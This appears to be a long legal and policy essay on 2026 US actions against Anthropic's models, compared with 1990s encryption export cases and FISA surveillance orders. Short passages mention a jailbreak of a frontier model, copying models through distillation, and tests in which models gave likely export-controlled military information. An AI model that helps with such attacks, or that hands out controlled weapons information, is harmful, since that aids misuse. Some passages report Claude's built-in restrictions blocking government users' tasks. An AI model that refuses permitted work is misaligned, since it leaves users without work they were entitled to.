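| Result | Designation annulled | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

The Pentagon's case before Lin rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

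Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government did not rebut this. Later in the case, it argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin observed that other suppliers of opaque AI models could do the same, so only the Pentagon's lack of "trust" set Anthropic apart. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

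The government's lawyers had argued for a softer test. At a hearing on July 30, they said AI models were so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That description is fair, and it is a reason to be careful with the technology. But Lin did not have to understand the inside of a neural network to find that the Pentagon had misunderstood who controlled the software. She only needed to compare the memorandum with Anthropic's answer.

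Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Lin had considered a similar refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found nothing sinister in it. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

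Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The court had signalled this view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court contrasted a limited financial risk to one company with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges still called the questions "novel and difficult" in the April order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

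Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic's lawyer had told the court that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was legally required to look for less intrusive measures, such as not buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Lin was also reviewing a ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. By June, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation under the 2018 act and received an answer, which may help explain why the D.C. Circuit thought the company had been able to contest the decision. But the judges also disagreed about substance. Lin asked for evidence that Anthropic itself might commit sabotage,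 while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon could not count on the product to do what it wanted in wartime.

Both rulings could still be overturned. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

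### From buying a model to restricting one

Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon, like any buyer, can use another model if it dislikes Claude's restrictions. The government needs a better justification to order a company to stop serving the public, because it is then using its power over other people's business. Lin made a similar distinction when she refused to treat the Pentagon's measures as ordinary contract decisions, because officials had acted as a regulator by ordering private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

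The June 12 letter was regulation of this kind, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning should help the government less here. Officials know more than judges about what the military needs from its software, but they have no similar advantage in knowing what Legion, a bank or a hospital needs. Still, Legion filed in Washington, so any appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling would carry weight. Its judges might see foreign military use of a model as the sort of risk that officials should balance.

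Anthropic would also struggle to repeat its free speech victory. Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures in posts that attacked the company's politics and "arrogance", and Lin relied heavily on those posts. Lutnick's letter gave no such motive and no factual basis. Officials benefit from saying less, because a judge can compare a bad explanation with the evidence but can't test a missing one unless she can order the government to produce more. The APA requires the agency to supply its record, but in an export case the claimant may first have to overcome the government's objections to a constitutional claim.

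Both sides of the Pentagon dispute accept that courts have some role. Nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit that judges shouldn't simply defer whenever the executive invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the danger of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But it agrees with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

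### What officials have to disclose

Some of the government's reasons may be secret, and a company can't answer reasons it hasn't seen. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit adopted an approach that protects secrets but still gives the company something to answer.

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon, some of them near restricted naval airspace. Citing security, President Obama ordered the company to sell them. Ralls had received no explanation of the evidence, and the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure as unfair. Before taking the company's property, officials had to tell it about the action, show it the evidence that wasn't classified, and let it respond.

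Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote the *Ralls* opinion. Ralls won another chance to argue its case but did not get its wind farms back, and the dispute ended in a settlement the next year. The case is useful to a developer facing an export order because it suggests that a general bar on judicial review does not necessarily bar a due process claim.

The D.C. Circuit applied the same approach in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. According to Lin's order, the ruling requires officials to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and allow at least a written reply before acting, unless they show a particular need for urgency. Here too, the court sent the decision back without cancelling it.

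*Ralls* protects a company poorly if officials classify everything that matters, because the company may then receive little more than press cuttings and a heading. The judge can usually read the secret evidence privately, but nobody who knows the company's side can point out mistakes in it.

The Supreme Court avoided the problem of secret evidence in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The justices unanimously upheld the law on the public record alone, mainly because of the risk that China could get data on about 170 million American users. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider the secret evidence.

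The TikTok case shows that the government can win a major security case without asking judges to rely on secrets. The comparison with June is limited because Congress had debated the TikTok law and given the company months to respond, so the Court had a public case to assess. Lutnick's letter contained no comparable case. The Court also deferred heavily to the government's predictions about Chinese behaviour. A public explanation of the Anthropic order might have survived review with the same deference, which gave officials a reason to write one.

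### Weighing the June 12 letter

Courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

Anthropic's private interest was large, since it lost its two best models for 18 days under threat of criminal penalties. The loss was temporary, which weakens that interest somewhat, but nobody knew on June 12 that it would be.

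The risk of a mistake was high because officials appear to have made the decision without a written exchange about the evidence. A day might have been enough for Anthropic to present its comparison with weaker models and for officials to check it. Lin's case is a close parallel, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding about access to installed models if anyone had shown the company the memorandum beforehand. However, the government says officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate before they sent the letter, which would have given the company some warning.

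If the threat was real, the government's interest was very strong. Courts let officials act before giving notice in an emergency. Officials can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning, for example, because the group might otherwise move the money. A jailbreak is similar in that a warning might prompt attackers to use the model as much as possible before it was withdrawn. But warning Anthropic is different from warning the public. Officials had also reportedly been considering export controls for weeks, which makes it harder to explain why there was no time for a confidential letter and a reply.

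A judge would probably uphold the order itself if officials could show that they feared immediate misuse. The following two weeks are harder to defend. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court let them suspend him without a hearing first, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it, and the June shutdown lasted even longer, at 18 days.

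Nobody independent of the officials who gave the original order had to decide whether it was justified. The government could argue that those officials' daily talks with Anthropic, which produced a fix, were as good as a hearing. But the company was negotiating under threat of prosecution, and the decision to lift the controls depended partly on what the company promised for the future.

### Costs that only users know

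The *Mathews* test leaves out most of the people harmed. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's eligibility for public funding, so many elderly residents would have to move. The Supreme Court accepted that moving might harm them but held that they had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly.

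An AI customer is in much the same position. Legion may have standing because the order caused its losses, but still have no constitutional right to a hearing because the order was addressed to Anthropic. It has a slightly better argument that officials targeted its own workforce, because it had Canadian developers. But they worked from Canada, so they had no constitutional rights of their own that could strengthen Legion's case.

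This rule is sensible for most purposes, since the government could hardly hold a hearing for every customer of every company it regulates. It works less well for access decisions, because neither officials nor the developer have all the information needed to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause. For example, Anthropic can see how much a hospital uses a model but may not know that the hospital is halfway through repairing the software that runs its pharmacy.

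Secrecy about the threat does not excuse this gap. Officials can ask users what would happen if a model went offline without telling them why they want to know. An invented example shows how much the answer might matter. Suppose officials believe that an 18-day shutdown would remove a 2% chance of an attack costing $10 billion:

*expected harm avoided* = 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

If they guess that the shutdown costs users $5 million a day, the total is $90 million and the order looks worthwhile. But if the true figure is $15 million a day, the total is $270 million and the order does more harm than good. The probability and size of the attack may both depend on secret intelligence, but the daily cost, which changes the decision, comes from hospitals, banks and software companies.

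Some users will exaggerate, as companies do when a regulator asks what a rule would cost, but officials can ask for evidence. Consulting users on the day of an emergency order would be a more serious problem because it would be slow and might alert an attacker. Officials could collect most of the information beforehand, for example by asking large customers each year which essential services depend on a model and how long they could manage without it. After the order, officials could take written submissions within 72 hours and decide whether to exempt anyone.

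Courts are unlikely to require any of this under the Constitution, because of *O'Bannon*, but Congress could require it by statute. The FRONTIER Act would already give the developer a hearing after an emergency order. A short clause could let affected users submit evidence to the same hearing, and another could let them go to court if officials ignored the evidence. Congress would also have to make that clause apply to export orders, or section 4821 would leave users in the same position as Legion in June.

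## Do controls on software work, and do they need secrecy? The encryption export fights

American officials had tried to license software on security grounds long before the June 12 letter. For most of the 1990s, anyone in the United States needed the government's permission to send strong encryption software abroad, and officials said they could not make some of the facts behind the policy public. Three people sued the government. It eventually gave up most of the controls, so we can now see what they achieved and how much secrecy they needed.

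### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the same rules as weapons. Its munitions list covered tanks, body armour, radar and software that could keep information secret.

Officials openly stated their main reason for the export controls. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States. Officials were less willing to discuss how much good encryption foreigners already had. If the NSA had explained which foreign products worried it, other governments could have worked out which ones it was able to read.

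The controls depended mainly on key length. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, then the leading web browser, came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for most other people.

In November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. Under the new terms Commerce published in the Federal Register (1996), a company could export 56-bit products after a single review if it promised to develop key recovery, a system in which someone keeps a spare key that officials can obtain with legal authority. Foreign customers had little reason to buy products if the U.S. government could get the spare key, and officials dropped the key recovery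 condition for 56-bit products in 1998.

These limits were public, unlike the threshold for a covered frontier model. Publishing them let foreign governments guess that the NSA could break 40-bit keys, but companies had to know what they could sell. A company that designed its product to exactly meet the limit was doing what officials wanted, because a 40-bit key is weak. But a model that a developer has tuned to score just below a cyber threshold might still be dangerous, so officials have a better argument for hiding an exact threshold now than they did in the 1990s.

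### What 16 extra bits mean

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the attacker's work by:

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

The table shows how long trying every key takes at two speeds. On average, an attacker will find the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 100 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3 hours | 12 seconds |
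| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 23 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²³ years | 10²⁰ years |

The faster speed is roughly that of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000 to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government had approved this 56-bit cipher for its own unclassified data, and banks relied on it. That July, the machine found a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

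Law enforcement officials had told Congress that breaking a single DES message took thousands of computers and several months. Outsiders could settle the question only by building a machine that could break DES themselves. The machine also showed that 56-bit keys, which officials had treated as strong enough to need special export conditions, no longer protected anyone from a well-funded criminal.

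### A book, a disk and a website

In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code, or human-readable form, of several encryption programs. The department answered within three weeks that its rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department and lost both times, the second in June 1995.

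In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled for the government. The arms export law barred courts from reviewing the classification, and Richey rejected Karn's constitutional claims. Karn had argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey replied that the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". He also found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort.

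That is true for one person with one book, but a foreign government would have to type the code only once. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and turned it back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the program, his academic paper about it and his instructions in plain English. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) held for a divided appeals court that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression.

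Fletcher objected both to what officials restricted and to how they made their decisions. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, without a firm deadline, but could not ask a court to review the final decision. Lutnick's letter set out even less procedure than these export rules.

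Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. National security could still justify a restriction, but the government had to show that the harms were real and that the restriction would reduce them.

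Martin and Richey disagreed about how much officials had to prove. Martin wanted evidence of real harm, while Richey would not examine whether the disk made any difference. A court that followed Richey would probably refuse to consider Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. A court that followed Martin would have to consider the argument if the court first accepted that the letter restricted speech.

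All three men had a public procedure for getting a written decision about a particular item, unlike a hospital that wanted Mythos 5 in 2026. Karn also got two internal appeals, though they were slow.

### How Bernstein's victory disappeared

The government asked a larger panel of judges to rehear Bernstein's case, and the court withdrew Fletcher's opinion. Before the rehearing could take place, the Commerce Department loosened its rules in January 2000. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court then sent the case back to the trial court. Junger's case also went back so that a judge could consider the new rules.

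Bernstein thought the new rules were still too strict and continued his lawsuit. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said officials would not enforce several parts of them against researchers. In 2003 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that she wrote he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" over a specific activity.

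*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a commentary published that month, accused the government of relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down. That motive is hard to prove, because officials were also under pressure from the software industry and may simply have changed their minds. Either way, Bernstein ended eight years of litigation with a promise that officials would leave him alone, but without a binding appeals court ruling that required them to.

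Anyone who challenges a withdrawn AI order, as Legion LegalTech did, faces the same danger. Legion's position is weaker than Bernstein's in one respect, because the government assured Bernstein that his work was allowed, while Lutnick kept the power to reimpose his controls.

### Could the policy be debated in public?

In May 1996 the National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study requested by the Defense Department. Thirteen of the 16 experts on the study's committee had security clearances. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the members included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general.

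The cleared members concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified material. They accepted that such material was important "to operational matters in specific cases", but said it was not essential to understanding why the policy existed or how it should change. The National Research Council also complained that the government had not fully explained why it rejected some alternatives.

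Six months later, Clinton took a different view on one point, determining in Executive Order 13026 that exporting encryption could harm national security even if foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere. He added that officials could not disclose facts about foreign availability, or let courts review them, without revealing or implicating classified information.

The committee and Clinton do not completely contradict each other, because the committee was writing about the policy as a whole and Clinton about one set of facts. A foreign product might look as good as an American one but have a flaw that only the NSA knew about, and officials could hardly announce that. However, foreign availability was the main objection to the whole policy, so by keeping the facts about it secret, Clinton removed much of what critics wanted to argue about. Much of the evidence was also publicly available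 in shops and catalogues. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

Applied to 2026, the study supports publishing the voluntary framework, including who can become a trusted partner and how long a review can last, because those are questions of general policy. It gives less support for publishing the whole file on Fable 5, which is closer to an operational matter in a specific case.

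The committee also shows how outsiders can check a claim that rests on secret information without publishing that information. Officials could have told an uncleared critic that he would agree with them if he knew what they knew, but they could not say that to the committee member who had been deputy director of the NSA. No similar public study of the 2026 framework seems to exist.

### What the controls bought, and what they left behind

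Officials could argue that the controls gave American intelligence several valuable years. When much of the world first went online in the 1990s, export versions of popular software had encryption that the NSA could presumably break. Criminals and foreign officials who used ordinary software often had weak protection by default, even if a determined person could find something better. Even a temporary control can be useful, because a delay of five years can help an intelligence agency a great deal.

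The National Research Council partly agreed with the officials. It found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the worldwide spread of encryption, but that over the long term they could only slow the spread of products, not contain the knowledge behind them. This is the best public evidence for the officials' view because most members of the council's committee could see classified material. Nobody without a clearance can tell how much intelligence the delay produced, or whether the NSA could have got it in other ways.

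The study found that the controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption in the United States, since a company that sells one product worldwide has little reason to make a stronger version for Americans. The committee wanted the government to support the broad use of encryption, but it did not want to abolish export controls.

Under the January 2000 rules, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. But many web servers and browsers kept the old export-grade options, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them.

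The first, called FREAK, let an attacker positioned between a user and a website trick some browsers into accepting a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys work differently from DES keys, so a 512-bit RSA key is weak despite its length. An attacker could break one in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. The second flaw, Logjam, let an attacker use a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys, and affected about 8% of the top million websites that used encryption.

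The export rules were only one cause of FREAK. Programmers had kept obsolete options for years after they stopped needing them, and the attack also depended on a separate browser bug. Still, a weakness that officials had wanted in foreigners' software put Americans at risk 15 years later. A hosted AI model is less likely to leave old weaknesses in use, because its developer can change the safeguards for every user at once.

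### The June 12 letter as export law

Lutnick cited two legal authorities in his letter to Anthropic. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The other was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls.

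Section 744.22 allows officials to act by private letter, but only over the risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that risk plausible, given what the models could reportedly do. The law firm found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. A bank in Toronto, for example, is not a foreign military intelligence service, although officials could reply that a spy might pose as the bank.

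Section 4817 is broader and mentions letters to individual companies as one form of interim control, which helps Lutnick's case. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving other agencies and public notice, and Lutnick's order had no interagency review. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), written on June 18 and published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's process.

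Whichever authority Lutnick relied on, the order also needed an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible but thought the answer depended on what the government meant to control. There are three main possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would cover | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, or anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
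| Access to the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has said that remote access to software is not an export |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | The letter identified no such information |

The theory based on access to the weights is the strongest. An Anthropic researcher from India who works with the weights in the United States probably receives the model's technology, a kind of transfer the deemed-export rule covers. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the people needed to fix the model. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5 but left most other foreigners covered. The first part of the order he gave up was therefore the one with the best legal basis. That made practical sense, but it left the rest dependent on a weaker theory.

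Most of the order depended on treating access as an export. Foreign users inside the United States were covered only if using the model amounted to a "release" of its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but none of its weights or code. Commerce had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the department's website in June and that companies had widely relied on them.

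Commerce's best reply is that a user can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability, the difference between using a model and receiving it becomes less clear.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards to a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. It would be odd to count the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers as a release when the same possibility does not count for a program. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on suspicious bulk use much better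 than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

A model's answer can contain technical information that the export rules already control. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers about several kinds of military equipment. Without any jailbreak, every model produced information likely to be controlled under the arms export rules for at least one kind of equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. The result supports controls on dangerous answers, which filters can target. It gives much less support to a ban on all answers to foreigners, which would also block help with a spreadsheet.

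A precedent also counts against Legion's claim that the law on economic emergencies protects AI models as "informational materials." Bernstein made a similar argument about encryption software, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) rejected it because that law does not protect items the government controls under its separate export legislation. The court then ruled for Bernstein on free speech grounds.

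### A bill to cover remote access

Congress was already considering whether to close the gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. A major aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting online the advanced AI chips they could not legally buy. The bill was still pending when Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30.

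Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce needed new authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and one chamber's vote does not settle what the 2018 act means.

The bill would strengthen the government's legal position without giving users any standing. It would amend the 2018 act, which already excludes most court review of export decisions. Unless Congress added procedures, a future secretary could send another private letter with less fear of losing in court. Lawmakers who want both a clear power and some accountability would have to add requirements for notice, reasons and a time limit to the bill.

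Commerce already has a faster public option than ordinary rulemaking. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category in the export rules for technologies that officials want to control before they decide on a permanent classification. In January 2020 the department used this category for AI software that analyses satellite imagery. It published a technical description, applied the control at once and invited comments afterwards. A similar notice in 2026 could have described the cyber capabilities that worried officials without publishing the jailbreak.

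The letter has influenced developers despite doubts about its legality. Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the path in Trump's June 2 order, S&P Global reported. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework has to consider the threat of such limits even if its lawyers think Commerce would eventually lose.

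### Where the comparison fails

The encryption cases help an AI developer less than they might seem to. Bernstein and Junger won their free speech rulings because they wrote source code partly to communicate with other programmers. Nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation, so weights look more like object code. A model's answers are much closer to ordinary speech, but a court would have to decide whose speech they are and whether a foreign user abroad has any right to receive them.

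Encryption also mainly protected the people who used it. The government objected that it protected the wrong people too, and weaker keys made every user less safe. A cyber model can harm people who never use it, so officials have a stronger reason to restrict one than they had to restrict Netscape. But defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws, so a hospital that loses access loses some protection, as a bank did when it had to use a 40-bit key.

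The largest difference from encryption software is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can control something physical. That argument fits encryption software, which anyone could copy onto a disk or print in a book, but it is less convincing for Fable 5, which became unavailable worldwide within hours of the letter.

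Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more convincingly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. A control on one developer's model does not stop a foreign developer from training its own. The encryption controls never fully contained strong products, but they slowed their spread for years. An order against a single hosted model is almost completely effective at once, but may lose much of its value within months as rivals catch up.

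Leaks in the export controls also limited the damage from bad encryption policy. A foreign bank that thought the American rules were foolish could buy a German or Israeli product, and a programmer could type in the code from Schneier's book. On the evening of June 12, customers had no similar way to get access to Fable 5. If officials had misjudged the risk, the mistake affected every user until Lutnick corrected it.

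## Can secret orders be supervised? Interception orders to telecom companies

Karn, Bernstein and Junger could show the government's letters to anyone, but a phone or email company that receives a surveillance order usually has to keep it secret, especially from the customer whose messages officials want to read. For decades, the United States and Britain have looked for ways to supervise these orders without exposing them. They have tried a secret court, security-cleared lawyers, inspectors, oversight boards, and tribunals that hear complaints from people who can't prove they were watched. Some of these have caught serious mistakes, and several could work for decisions about who may use an AI model.

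### The company in the middle

Intelligence agencies need help from companies because most private messages pass through company equipment. An agency typically supplies a phone number or email address, and the company hands over messages sent to or from it. The order is secret because a target who knew about it would stop using the account, so the target can't object. The target's friends and colleagues, whose messages the agency also collects, don't know about the order either.

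That leaves the company, which has seen the order and has lawyers who could challenge it. But the company would be defending somebody else's privacy at its own expense. It also has reasons to cooperate, because US law entitles companies to payment for their help and protects them from lawsuits over it.

### How a Section 702 order works

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The statute and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describe these steps:

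1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It includes rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep and searching what they collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the certification. It either approves it for up to a year or orders the government to fix it.
3. The government sends a company a directive to help.
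4. Agencies choose the individual targets themselves.
5. The company complies or asks the court to change or cancel the directive. A judge has five days to decide whether the challenge deserves a full review, and normally 30 days to rule.
6. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it and then to punish it for contempt. Either side can appeal to a special review court and then to the Supreme Court.

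The court therefore approves the rules, and officials apply them to individuals. No court could examine every target individually, since US intelligence officials estimate that there were 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

A company can challenge a secret order and win. In 2022 one persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that part of a directive went beyond the law, because the services it covered did not count as electronic communication services. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the review court agreed in 2023 and noted that Congress could update the definition. Congress broadened it in 2024. The public version of the first court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) still omits the company's name.

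Section 702 is no longer in force. Congress extended it by six weeks on April 30, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), but let it lapse on June 12, the day of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies had made renewal harder by leading Democrats to oppose an extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

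The lapse changed little at first, because the court had approved new certifications in March and existing directives stay in force until they expire. One advocacy group calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies can still challenge directives, and that the court can still hold companies in contempt. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), but they had not done so by early December. This very large surveillance programme has now run for almost six months under an expired statute and a March court order that remains unpublished, although two senior senators asked for the order's release in the spring.

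### Yahoo's challenge

In 2007 the government sent Yahoo directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In November the government asked the surveillance court to compel the company to comply.

The court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008, according to a statement released with the case files by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2014). On May 9 the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt, and the judge refused to suspend his order during Yahoo's appeal. The company had to start handing over data while still arguing that the demand was illegal, as Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine* pointed out. PBS quotes Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell,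 as saying that the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. At that rate, refusing to comply from May 9 until the appeal ruling on August 22 would have cost Yahoo about $26 million.

Yahoo lost the appeal too, but the review court first held that the company had standing to raise its customers' rights. This was essential because the customers did not know there was anything to object to. A court that followed this reasoning might let an AI developer argue on behalf of its users, including those who could not sue on their own.

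Yahoo's lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the government's case. The released list of documents includes government briefs and a classified appendix that went to the judges alone. Six years later, parts of the file were still "unknown even to our team", Bell wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014).

The review court, which ruled for the government, published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that left out Yahoo's name. Most of the file stayed sealed until September 2014. The public didn't know about the dispute while the case was under way. But officials got the court's permission during the case to show documents from it to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

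### The companies that did not object

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration asked phone companies to help with surveillance that no court had approved. Several agreed, but Qwest reportedly refused because the government had no court order. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits after newspapers revealed the programme in late 2005.

Congress ended most of these lawsuits in 2008 with the same law that created Section 702. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, protects companies that helped with a programme the president authorised between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007. The programme had to be aimed at preventing terrorist attacks, and the company needed a written request from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. No court in those cases decided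 whether the companies had broken the law.

The immunity was defensible. The companies had acted soon after a terrible attack, on the government's assurance that the programme was legal, and punishing them might have made others hesitate in the next emergency. But it also taught companies that cooperating was safer than insisting on a court ruling. Yahoo insisted on one and faced ruinous fines, while the companies that cooperated without one received immunity.

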